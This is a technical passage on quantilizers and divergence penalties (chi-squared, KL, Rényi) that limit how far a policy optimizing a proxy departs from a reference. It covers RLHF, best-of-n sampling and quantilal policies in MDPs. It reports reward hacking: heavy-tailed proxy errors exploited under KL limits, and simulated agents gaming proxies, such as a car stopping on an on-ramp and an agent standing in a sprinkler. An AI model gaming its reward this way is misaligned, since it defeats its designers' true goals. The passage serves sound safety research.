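One way to do this is to replace each proxy score with a probability distribution over what the action might be worth. The designers then test these distributions on held-out actions drawn from γ, measuring how much probability each one gives to the action's true value. The system stays close to γ if the fit is poor and selects harder if it is good. It plans for the worst true utilities that are still plausible given the test result, so it may rule out a high-scoring action whose value is very uncertain.

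The method is attractive because it uses evidence about the proxy to set how hard the system optimizes, so the designers don't have to pick q by hand. But as before, a test on actions from γ will usually miss the rarest ones, and it can't include any that γ never produces. The method also permits strong optimization only when the proxy is very accurate, so developers who want a more capable system will be tempted to bypass the limit.

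### Effects far in the future

The cost assumption is harder to satisfy when actions have long-range side effects. An ordinary email can change who meets whom, and the consequences decades later may be enormous, for better or worse. If U* includes these consequences, then common actions in γ have very large hidden costs or benefits, which cancel out only on average. MIRI reports that Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In this case, neither costs nor benefits have a limit, and only imitation has a guarantee.

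A quantilizer without a guarantee may still do no harm. Suppose each of the five actions comes in two equally likely versions with the same proxy score, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden loss of 1,000. If the 0.1-quantilizer treats both versions alike, its expected hidden reward is 0, the same as for γ. The average overestimate is 500, so the standard formula favors imitation, even though quantilizing would not lower the expected hidden reward.

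Now suppose the harmful versions score very slightly higher, perhaps because they produce a result sooner but cause problems later. The quantilizer still takes both versions of D and E. But C is the boundary action, so the quantilizer fills C's share entirely from the harmful version. That share is half of all its decisions, so the expected hidden loss is 500.

It therefore matters whether the proxy's ranking is related to the distant effects. If a system cannot predict those effects, there is often little reason to expect a relation. A very capable system might be able to predict them and use them to raise its score. The same email, chosen by such a system, would no longer be an arbitrary draw from the emails that humans send.

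The assumption that hidden effects can only be harmful, never beneficial, is more reasonable when the task is narrow and doing somewhat better than a human is enough, so that q can stay high. Everything important should also appear in either the objective or the demonstrations, and the system should not give up rare actions that have large benefits outside the objective. This last condition is easy to overlook. For example, a quantilizer that ranks a scientist's habits by the number of papers they produce might drop the time spent checking other people's results, and the loss would not show up in the proxy.

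According to MIRI, Taylor's *targeted impact* requires the quantilizer to have low impact in a restricted domain that the designers specify, but not overall. The hope is to get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximization without a matching rise in costs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that this seems to produce the same algorithm as an ordinary quantilizer, because Taylor's argument ends in exactly the same condition. The post's author can't see where the improvement comes from but suspects that they are missing something.

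One possible answer is to keep the algorithm and redefine C. Suppose a system proposes designs for new drugs, and doctors test every design before anyone uses it. The designers could define C to include only harm that reaches the world by another route, such as harm from a proposal whose text manipulates the doctors who read it. The 1/q guarantee then applies only to this harm, because a drug's effects on patients, however large, are no longer part of C.

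On this reading, the objection is right that targeted impact doesn't make a quantilizer with a given γ and q behave differently. The designers gain an assumption that is more likely to be true, because they no longer have to claim that the system's intended effects contain no large hidden benefits. But the guarantee no longer protects anyone from a bad drug, so that protection has to come from the doctors' tests.

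## How assumptions about the penalty determine the measure of distance

The cap on probability ratios allows for hidden costs that grow in proportion to an action's rarity. If designers have reason to believe that costs grow more slowly, the adversary has fewer cost functions to choose from, and the worst-case cost of a policy becomes a different *divergence*, or measure of how far the policy departs from γ. The usual training methods for language models limit the KL divergence rather than the largest probability ratio, so they implicitly make a different assumption about hidden costs.

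### Three assumptions about cost

For any policy S whose support lies within that of γ, the expected hidden cost is Σ γ(a)r(a)C(a), where r(a) = S(a)/γ(a) is the probability ratio.

Suppose first that the average *square* of the cost is at most 1, so that Σ γ(a)C(a)² ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ γ(a)r(a)C(a) ≤ √(Σ γ(a)r(a)²) × √(Σ γ(a)C(a)²) ≤ √(Σ γ(a)r(a)²).

The sum under the last root is 1 plus the *chi-squared divergence*, which is defined as

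χ² = Σ (S(a) − γ(a))²/γ(a).

The worst-case expected cost is therefore √(1 + χ²). The adversary achieves it by making each action's cost proportional to its ratio, instead of putting the entire cost on one action.

Now suppose that the average *exponential* of the cost is at most e, so that Σ γ(a)e^C(a) ≤ e. (With this limit, a cost of 1 on every action is just allowed, as it is under the other two assumptions.) The relevant measure is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler:

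KL = Σ S(a) ln r(a).

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality connects it to the cost:

Σ S(a)C(a) ≤ KL + ln Σ γ(a)e^C(a).

The proof multiplies each γ(a) by e^C(a) and divides by the total, Z, to get a new distribution. The KL divergence of S from this new distribution is KL − Σ S(a)C(a) + ln Z. KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality. Since ln Z is at most 1, the expected cost is at most 1 + KL. The adversary can reach this bound with C(a) = 1 + ln r(a), unless S makes some action less than 1/e times as likely as γ does. In that case the formula would require a negative cost, and the true worst case is somewhat lower.

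| Assumption about C under γ | Highest possible cost of E | The same if E were ten times rarer | Worst-case expected cost of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Largest ratio |
| Average square at most 1 | 31.6 | 100 | √(1 + χ²) |
| Average exponential at most e | 7.4 | 9.8 | At most 1 + KL |

Designers who rely on a KL limit in effect assume that the worst harm an action could do grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

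### The Rényi family

All three measures are related to a single family. For a positive order α other than 1, the *Rényi divergence* is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ γ(a)r(a)^α,

and limits fill in the missing orders. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) lists the special cases. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and order infinity is the logarithm of the largest ratio. Chi-squared is not itself a Rényi divergence, but limiting it is equivalent to limiting order 2. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so the same numerical limit is stricter at a higher order.

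Other orders correspond to other powers of the cost. If the average of C^p is at most 1 for some p above 1, Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a worst-case cost of (Σ γ(a)r(a)^α)^(1/α), where α = p/(p − 1). For example, an assumption about the average cube of the cost leads to order 1.5. No power leads to KL, because although α approaches 1 as p grows, the assumption becomes a ceiling of 1 on every cost, and then no policy within the support needs a limit.

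The post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* suggests using this family to interpolate between imitating and maximizing. The system would maximize its score minus a multiple of the Rényi divergence from γ. At order infinity, the result is a quantilizer. A comment on the post points out that order 0 amounts to plain maximization, because a policy can almost always take the best action and copy γ the rest of the time without increasing the divergence.

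### What each limit allows

If no ratio is above 10, as with a 0.1-quantilizer, every Rényi divergence is at most ln 10. So χ² is at most 9, and KL is at most ln 10, or about 2.30. But a policy can meet either of these limits and still take some action far more than ten times as often as γ does.

A policy that puts probability s on E departs least from γ if it scales down the other four actions in equal proportion. Its chi-squared divergence is then (s − 0.001)²/(0.001 × 0.999), which reaches 9 when s is about 0.096. Its KL divergence is s ln(s/0.001) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/0.999), which doesn't reach ln 10 until s is about 0.43.

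The next table shows the policy with the highest expected proxy score under each limit.

| Limit | Most probability allowed on E | Best expected proxy | Probability of E under the best policy | Expected cost if E costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio 10 | 1% | 4.95 | 1% | 10 |
| χ² = 9 | 9.6% | 11.7 | 9.1% | 91 |
| KL = ln 10 | 43% | 44.3 | 43% | 432 |

The chi-squared and KL policies are reasonable if their assumptions are true. If E has the highest cost that a policy's assumption allows, the expected cost is 2.9 for the chi-squared policy and 3.2 for the KL policy. But if E costs 1,000, both assumptions are false, even though the average cost under γ is still 1.

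A stronger assumption doesn't always give a better guarantee. When E is worthless and the proxy is otherwise right, the average overestimate is 0.1 and the root-mean-square overestimate is 3.16. The ratio bound limits the 0.1-quantilizer's expected loss to 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is its actual value, while the chi-squared bound limits it to 8.2. If the proxy instead overestimated every action by 0.1, the ratio bound would still be 1, but the chi-squared bound would be 0.26. So the chi-squared bound is better when errors are spread over many actions, and the ratio bound is better when they are concentrated in a few rare ones.

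### KL limits and heavy-tailed errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score well on a *reward model*, a learned predictor of human preferences. They subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times the trained model's KL divergence from the reference, which is the language model before this training. Under the policy that maximizes this objective, the probability of each action a is proportional to its reference probability times e^(U(a)/β), where U(a) is the reward model's score.

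The exponential makes the policy very sensitive to β when one score stands out. In the five-action example, lowering β from 20 to 10 raises the probability of E from 12% to 95%. If the penalty is instead β times half of χ², the same change raises that probability from 0.6% to 1.1%.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers the case where the proxy's error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The expected value of e^(λ × error) is then infinite for every λ > 0, so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no finite bound on the expected error. The paper proves that some policies then have an arbitrarily high expected proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If true utility is light-tailed, a KL divergence close to zero keeps expected true utility close to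 its level under the reference, so almost all of the increase in proxy score is error.

The proof uses a policy that makes extreme errors much more likely than they are under γ, but still very rare. For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under γ, for every t above 1. A policy could copy γ except for raising the chance of an error above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. This increases the average error by about 15, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The largest ratio of the policy's probabilities to γ's is 10¹³ and χ² is about 10⁸, so a modest limit on either would exclude this policy. In general, no policy can raise the average error by more than the square root of the product of χ² and the error's variance under γ. A limit on χ² therefore bounds the increase in average error even when the error has heavy tails, as long as that variance is finite.

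Kwa and colleagues also considered conditioning the reference distribution on a high proxy score, which is what a quantilizer does when γ is continuous. They assumed that the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Under these assumptions, expected true utility returns to its level under γ as the threshold rises, so the quantilizer ends up no better or worse than imitation. The ratio cap doesn't prevent this because raising the threshold lowers q, which loosens the cap.

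If errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes expected true utility grow without limit. This result depends heavily on independence. In the paper's counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true utility but is large only when true utility is between −1 and 1. Selecting for a high sum of true utility and error then mostly finds ordinary actions with large errors, so expected true utility stops growing. The paper gives its limit as 0, although with the distributions it specifies the limit should be 1.

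To see which case applies in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a language model with the larger one. The score distributions were mostly consistent with light tails, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

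This is some evidence that these models don't have the problem, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly imply a light-tailed error. Developers could also clip the score to remove its tail, but in a trading system, clipped rewards wouldn't distinguish very large gains or losses from even larger ones. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

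### Chi-squared methods for language models

Chi-squared has a practical advantage for learned proxies. Developers fit a reward model to responses drawn from the reference model, and a good fit means a small average squared error over those responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument uses this same average. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used this connection to modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

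DPO is equivalent to fitting a reward function under which the trained policy is optimal for a given KL penalty. Its training objective contains the term β ln r, where r is the probability of a response under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. χPO replaces this term with β(r + ln r), which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy's largest r is at most roughly 1 + R/β, whereas under KL alone it can be as large as e^(R/β).

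In the paper's example, a safe, common action is worth 0.5 and two rare actions are worth 1 and 0. The training data have a substantial chance of containing neither rare action, in which case the learned reward may swap their values. DPO with a weak penalty then puts most of its probability on the worthless action, and with a strong penalty it is too conservative. χPO can use a fairly weak penalty and still take the worthless action only rarely. More generally, with a suitable β, χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the reference model covers well. This guarantee assumes bounded rewards and a model flexible enough to represent the right policy, and its constants grow exponentially with R.

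In a summarization experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with each method and had GPT-4o compare the resulting summaries with a baseline. The figures are average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
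| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. The large gaps appear when the penalty is weak or training continues for longer. They arise partly because the same β is a stronger penalty in χPO, which stayed closer to the reference model. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is much less sensitive to a bad choice of β, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

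### Best-of-n sampling

Taking the best of n samples also limits departure from γ, without any explicit penalty. Suppose there are no ties, and let x be a response's percentile under γ, from 0 to 1. The best of n draws falls below x only if all n do, which has probability xⁿ. The probability ratio at x is the derivative of this, nxⁿ⁻¹, so it is never above n. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm:

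KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln x) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln x for the best of n is −1/n. With a finite list of responses, this is an upper limit on the KL divergence, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. For best-of-10 in the five-action example, the formula gives 1.40 and the actual value is 1.30.

A 1/n-quantilizer has the same largest ratio as best-of-n, but its KL divergence is larger, at ln n. The difference between the two divergences approaches 1 as n grows. The next table compares best-of-10 with two quantilizers, again assuming no ties.

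| | Largest ratio | χ² | KL | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 4.26 | 1.40 | 90.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 2.30 | 95.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 4.07 | 3.07 | 1.40 | 87.7 |

With a ratio cap of 10, the 0.1-quantilizer reaches a higher average percentile than best-of-10, because best-of-10 picks something outside the top tenth about 35% of the time. But best-of-10 reaches a higher average percentile than a quantilizer with the same KL divergence. Which method is better therefore depends on which hidden costs the designers are worried about.

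Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed how the choice of n affects true reward. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model under γ. The largest ratio of best-of-n is n, so 1 + χ² is at most n, and the loss from errors is at most of the order of ε√n. But a larger n also makes the sample more likely to contain a good response, so true reward tends to improve at first and can later decline. Even with the best n, the shortfall relative to a good policy can be of the order of ε^(2/3), while the lowest achievable by any method is of the order of ε. If ε is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n achieves a shortfall of the order of ε when the good policy's largest ratio is small.

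Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws samples from γ and keeps each one with a probability that depends on its score, so that the output approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. This policy is

S(a) = γ(a) × max(U(a) − λ, 0)/β,

where λ is the threshold at which the probabilities sum to 1.

For both the quantilizer and the chi-squared policy, the threshold is the score over which the average excess under γ equals the penalty weight (β or η). The quantilizer multiplies the γ-probability of every action above the threshold by the same factor, while the chi-squared policy uses a factor proportional to the action's excess. In the five-action example, a penalty weight of 0.1 puts both thresholds at 4.9, but the quantilizer takes E 2% of the time and the chi-squared policy takes it 95% of the time. The chi-squared policy can still exploit an extreme score, and only a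 larger β prevents this.

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm on mathematics and science questions, with up to 8,192 samples per question. On grade-school mathematics with their smallest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while that of the new algorithm did not fall. Results with better reward models were less clear. On a set of college-level questions, with a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the new algorithm improved on the base model by 14.3%, compared with 7.6% for best-of-8,192, but both margins of error were above 5 points. On grade-school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy by 13.1% and the new algorithm by 12.4%. The researchers tuned β for their own method but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n, which favours the new algorithm. They suggest that best-of-n did well because each answer was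 either right or wrong, and in that setting their theory predicts only a small advantage for chi-squared.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, observed the same rise and fall and called the turning point the *hacking threshold*. They proved that under best-of-n, expected true reward can change direction at most once as n increases, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe hacking as inevitable, but the theorem allows all four cases, and which one occurs depends on how true reward varies with the proxy score.

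A single turning point makes the best n easier to find. The HedgeTune algorithm searches for this n using responses that have both a proxy score and a true reward available. Like any test on samples from γ, it can miss rare disasters.

They also introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and keeps the best response. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same expected score. Developers can make the scores uniform by replacing each with its percentile under γ. Using percentiles also removes much of the danger of a KL limit. For percentile scores and β = 0.1, the KL-optimal policy has a largest ratio of almost exactly 10, far below the general bound of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In the five-action example, the KL policy favours E so strongly because E scores 95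 points more than D. Percentiles discard that gap, as a quantilizer does.

### Guarding only against learnable costs

Training a model to play the adversary restricts the hidden costs in a different way, to functions that the model can learn. If F is the set of these functions, the worst-case expected cost is the largest value, over every C in F, of

(expected C under S)/(expected C under γ).

If F contains every non-negative function, this is again the largest probability ratio. *Function-space regularized Rényi divergences* (2022) gives a related formula, in which the logarithm of this ratio is the highest value of 1 + ln(expected C under S) − (expected C under γ) over all positive, bounded functions C. The formula uses only averages under the two distributions, so a learner can estimate it from samples without knowing the probability of any individual action.

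Such a system is attractive mainly because developers could train it by gradient descent, much as in apprenticeship learning, where a system learns a task from an expert's behaviour.

Restricting the adversary also makes the policy less needlessly cautious. When action A was a routine message with 1,000 equally likely wordings, a policy that always used the same wording had a worst-case cost of 2,000. If every function in F assigns the same cost to all the wordings, the worst-case cost is 2, the same as for choosing A as a single action. For the same reason, the policy can use a sentence that γ never produces, provided every function in F assigns that sentence about the same cost as some ordinary sentences.

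But the cost model may also treat different actions as equivalent. Suppose it does this with D and E. Together they have a probability of 0.05 under γ, so a cap of 10 on the worst-case cost allows the policy to take one or the other with probability 0.5, and all of that probability can go to E. Taking E and C with probability 0.5 each gives an expected proxy score of 51.5. If E costs 1,000, the expected hidden cost is 500, compared with 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer.

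Training may also fail to find the worst function in F, and then even the weaker guarantee doesn't hold. The betting version of the idea depends on how the designers count winnings. At fair odds, a bettor who maximizes expected winnings can expect to win the stake times the largest ratio. Maximizing the expected logarithm of winnings gives the KL divergence instead, and a penalty based on KL divergence has the same weakness against heavy tails.

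The proxy makes the problem with D and E worse because it ranks them very differently. A policy that searches for high scores will exploit any difference that raises the score but that the cost model can't detect. The cost model therefore has to distinguish between actions at least as finely as the proxy does, which becomes harder to ensure as the system gets better at finding unusual actions.

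## Penalty functions over sequences of decisions

So far the system has made a single choice, but most useful systems make many, and each choice changes the situation for the next. Designers must therefore decide whether the quantilizer should rank individual actions or whole courses of action, and the guarantee depends heavily on which they pick.

### Three ordinary moves

Suppose E, which has a probability of 0.001 and a proxy score of 100, is a plan of three moves. Humans make each move 10% of the time, whatever they did before, so they complete the plan with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Every other sequence of moves leads to A, B, C or D in the usual proportions.

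A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks whole sequences completes the plan with probability at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. If the system instead quantilizes each move separately, again with q = 0.1, it always completes the plan. The move that starts the plan has the highest expected score, because no other first move leaves E possible. Humans make that move a tenth of the time, so it fills the top tenth exactly and the system always takes it. The same happens at the second and third moves.

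Each move is at most ten times as likely as it is for a human, but over three moves the ratios multiply to 1,000. If E has a hidden cost of 1,000, the expected cost is 10 when the system ranks whole sequences and 1,000 when it ranks individual moves. In general, quantilizing n moves one at a time can multiply the expected cost by (1/q)ⁿ. Keeping the ratio for the whole sequence at 10 would require a q of about 0.46 for each of three moves, or about 0.98 for each of 100 moves, at which point the system does little more than imitate humans.

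### When separate decisions keep the 1/q bound

The ratios multiply because the harm in E depends on all three moves together. Suppose instead that the hidden cost of a run is a sum of separate costs, one for each decision, whose averages under γ add up to at most 1. Suppose also that the system faces the same decisions whatever it did earlier. Each decision's expected cost is then at most 1/q times its average under γ. These bounds add up, so the expected cost of the whole run is at most 1/q, no matter how many decisions it contains.

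Ranking whole sequences is the worse method in this case. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a run of 100 decisions with five actions each shows one way this can happen.

| Method | Expected total proxy | Average number of Es |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 189.5 | 0.1 |
| Whole run, q = 0.1 | about 279 | 1 |
| Each decision, q = 0.1 | 495 | 1 |

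About 9.5% of human runs contain at least one E, and these runs make up nearly all of the top tenth. The whole-run quantilizer therefore usually picks a run with one E and 99 ordinary decisions. Quantilizing each decision produces just as many Es, so the expected harm is the same if only E is harmful. But it also improves the other decisions.

The difference grows with the length of the run. A ratio cap of 10 limits χ² to 9, and the standard deviation of the proxy score under γ is about 3.27. Whole-run quantilizing over n decisions can therefore raise the average score per decision by at most 3 × 3.27/√n, which is less than 0.1 for 10,000 decisions.

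The bound can hold even if the decisions aren't fully independent, as long as the average hidden cost of the next move under γ stays small in *every situation the system might reach*. The three-move plan fails this condition. After the first two moves, a human would make the third 10% of the time, so the average cost in that situation is 100. Humans are in that situation only 1% of the time, so it adds only 1 to their overall average. Designers who checked only ordinary human behaviour would have little chance of noticing the problem.

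### Penalties on states

Between these two extremes, designers can attach the hidden cost to states of the world. The standard model for this is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of

- a finite set of states, with a probability for each of being the first;
- a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(t | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state t;
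- a reward R(s) for being in state s.

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy now gives a probability to each action in each situation. The reward R replaces the proxy U, and a reference policy σ (sigma), such as what a human would do, replaces γ. Later rewards count for less. The reward at step n, counting from 0, has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ, where the discount factor λ is between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1.

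Over a sequence of decisions, a *penalty function* P replaces the hidden cost and assigns an unknown harm P(s) ≥ 0 to each state s. Penalties add up over a run with the same weights as rewards.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is the share of discounted time that it spends in each state:

Z_π(s) = Σ (1 − λ)λⁿ × (probability that π is in state s at step n).

Both totals then become simple averages over states. The expected reward is Σ Z_π(s)R(s) and the expected penalty is Σ Z_π(s)P(s). The designers assume that the average penalty under the reference policy is at most 1:

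Σ Z_σ(s)P(s) ≤ 1.

This is the earlier assumption with states in place of actions, so the adversary again puts the entire penalty where the ratio is largest, here the ratio of Z_π(s) to Z_σ(s). The guaranteed value of a policy is therefore

Σ Z_π(s)R(s) − η × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)),

and a policy that maximizes it is called *quantilal*.

The single-choice quantilizer is a special case in which each of the five actions leads from a start state with no reward to a different state, where the system stays permanently. The occupancy ratios of these five states equal the old probability ratios, and the only change is that the rewards are multiplied by λ.

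In a longer process the system can only take actions, and it has to pass through some states to get to others, so many distributions over states are impossible. The system therefore can't simply sample states from the top fraction of Z_σ, and the quantilal policy has no description as simple as "draw from the top q".

If the system always makes the three moves in the plan, the states after the first, second and third moves have ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000. Under a cap of 10, it can complete the plan with probability at most 0.01, the same as when it ranks whole sequences. It could reach that limit by always making the first move and then copying humans. But if humans also reach the final state by other routes in a fifth of their runs, the system could always take those routes, and the final state's ratio would be only about 5. The cap restricts visits to unusual states, so it allows an unusual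 sequence of moves through familiar ones.

### Finding the policy

A quantilal policy can ignore the past, even when the reference policy has a memory. To see why, take any quantilal policy and look at the discounted time it spends in a state s. Build a new policy that, whenever it is in s, takes each action as often as the old one did during that time. The flow of probability between states is unchanged. The equations

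(time in s) = (1 − λ) × (chance of starting in s) + λ × (flow into s)

have only one solution, so the new policy has the same occupancy measure and the same guaranteed value. Its choices depend only on the current state, which makes it *stationary*. If the weights on later steps did not shrink by a constant factor, the policy might also need to know the step number.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and doesn't randomize. A quantilal policy may have to randomize, as the single-choice quantilizer does, because always taking the same action can raise the largest ratio. The best policy can also depend on where the process starts, because the starting point affects how rare each state is under σ.

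Designers can compute a quantilal policy by *linear programming*, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. Let x(s, a) be the share of discounted time in which the system is in s and takes a, and let M be the largest occupancy ratio. The program is to choose x and M to maximize

Σ x(s, a)R(s) − ηM

under three constraints:

- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action;
- Σ x(s, a), summed over the actions, satisfies the flow equation above for every s;
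- Σ x(s, a), summed over the actions, is at most M × Z_σ(s) for every s.

Dividing x(s, a) by the total time in s gives the probability of taking a in s. An MDP with 1,000 states and 10 actions gives a linear program with 10,001 variables, which is small for current software. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder here than ordinary optimization.

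If σ is stationary, the guaranteed value converges as λ approaches 1 and the system gives more weight to the distant future. The policy may keep changing as λ increases, whereas in an ordinary MDP a single policy is optimal for every λ close enough to 1.

The method requires the designers to know the transition probabilities and the reference policy's occupancy measure, and to list every state. These requirements are very hard to meet outside a simulation.

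### What an additive penalty leaves out

Adding up penalties state by state assumes that the harm of being in a state doesn't depend on what else happens in the run. Suppose doctors prescribe drug X to 10% of patients at a first visit and drug Y to 10% at a second, but give both to only one patient in 10,000 because the combination is dangerous. If the state records only the latest prescription, a system that gives both drugs to 10% of patients and neither to the rest has the same occupancy measure as the doctors. The ratio of the system's measure to the doctors' is then 1 in every state, even though the system gives the dangerous combination 1,000 times as often.

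The designers can fix this by including earlier prescriptions in the state. "Has taken both drugs" then becomes its own state, with a ratio of 1,000. But recording whether a patient has taken each of 20 drugs requires over a million states, and the designers have to know in advance which facts matter. If the state records the entire history, each state corresponds to exactly one sequence of events. The occupancy ratio is then the probability ratio of that sequence, so the method becomes whole-sequence quantilizing and is just as cautious over long runs.

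Discounting can also make a penalty miss harm that happens late. Suppose humans cause a permanent disaster with probability 0.001, always at the first step, and λ is 0.99. A system that certainly causes the same disaster, but 500 steps later, spends 0.0066 of its discounted time in the disaster state. That is about 6.6 times the human figure, so a cap of 10 on this ratio allows it. Discounting treats late harm as less important, which may be sensible for profits but is hard to defend for a disaster.

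### Correlation under a reference policy

A different assumption about the proxy gives a limit that developers can use in larger environments. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose proxies. A designer of self-driving cars might use average speed as a proxy for good traffic flow, because the two are correlated when people drive normally.

They call a reward function a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation, here written ρ (rho), with the true reward. They measure the correlation over states and actions drawn from the occupancy measure of a reference policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Requiring a positive correlation rules out functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The reference policy's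 true reward is a natural threshold because designers who end up below it would have done better to keep the reference policy.

In the five-action example, when E is worth 0, the proxy's correlation with true utility is 0.26. A maximizer earns 0 instead of 1.795, so this counts as reward hacking. If E is worth −1,000, the correlation falls to −0.94 and the proxy no longer meets the definition. The average-cost assumption still covers this case and, as before, leads to imitation.

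Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the reference policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the single-choice case. After rescaling, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy, and √χ² limits how much a new policy can gain by exploiting it.

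To maximize the bound, the system maximizes its proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Copying the reference policy makes the bound 0, so a policy with the highest possible bound can't earn less true reward than the reference.

It may not earn more reward, either. For every ρ between 0 and 1, the paper constructs an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above 0. The bound can also be very loose. For the 0.1-quantilizer with a worthless E, it allows a loss of 5.2 standard deviations of true utility, even though the quantilizer gains 2.1.

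When the reward is learned, designers can bound its correlation ρ with the true reward by measuring how well it fits. If the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, ρ is at least 1 − ε. But designers estimate this error from a finite sample, so they can still miss rare errors.

### Why limiting each step isn't enough

The usual RLHF penalty compares action probabilities, averaged over the states the trained policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general kind guarantees an improvement, whatever its divergence or scaling. For each such penalty, they construct an environment in which a policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalized objective but earns less true reward.

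The construction relies on a small change that the system repeats many times. Suppose the reference policy leaves a good state with probability 1% at each step, and the discount factor λ is 0.99. Starting in the good state, it spends about 50% of its discounted time there. A policy that leaves with probability 2% spends only 34% of its discounted time there, even though the KL divergence between the two policies' choices in that state is 0.004.

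KL divergences add up along a sequence, so making each of the three plan moves certain contributes ln 10 per move and 3 ln 10 in total, the KL divergence for the whole sequence. More generally, the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each step is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. In a given environment, the sum and the average differ only by the factor 1 − λ. A designer who penalizes the average therefore needs a much larger weight when runs are long, and a weight that worked on short tasks may be far too small for long ones.

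For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the distinction disappears, because the response doesn't affect the next prompt. Even if developers treat each token as a separate action, the discounted sum of the KL divergences equals the occupancy divergence, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Multi-turn conversations and tasks that use tools lack this property.

### Five tests

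Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in four simulated environments. They also compared χ² with KL in RLHF, where it makes no difference whether the limit applies to steps or occupancies.

| Environment | Proxy | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merging onto a highway | Average speed | Short average commute | Imitation of a standard model of human driving |
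| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out some political costs | Includes them | Imitation of hand-written and real government strategies |
| Insulin dosing | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | Low health risk for the patient | Imitation of a conventional automatic controller |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | Reward model with 70 million parameters | Reward model with 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuned language model with 1.4 billion parameters |
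| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Also pays for standing in a sprinkler, where all tomatoes look watered | Tomatoes actually watered | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

The proxy correlated with the true reward under each reference policy, but optimizing it without a limit led to reward hacking in all five cases. In the traffic simulation, a car learned to stop permanently on the on-ramp, which let cars on the highway keep up their speed but left the cars behind it waiting indefinitely.

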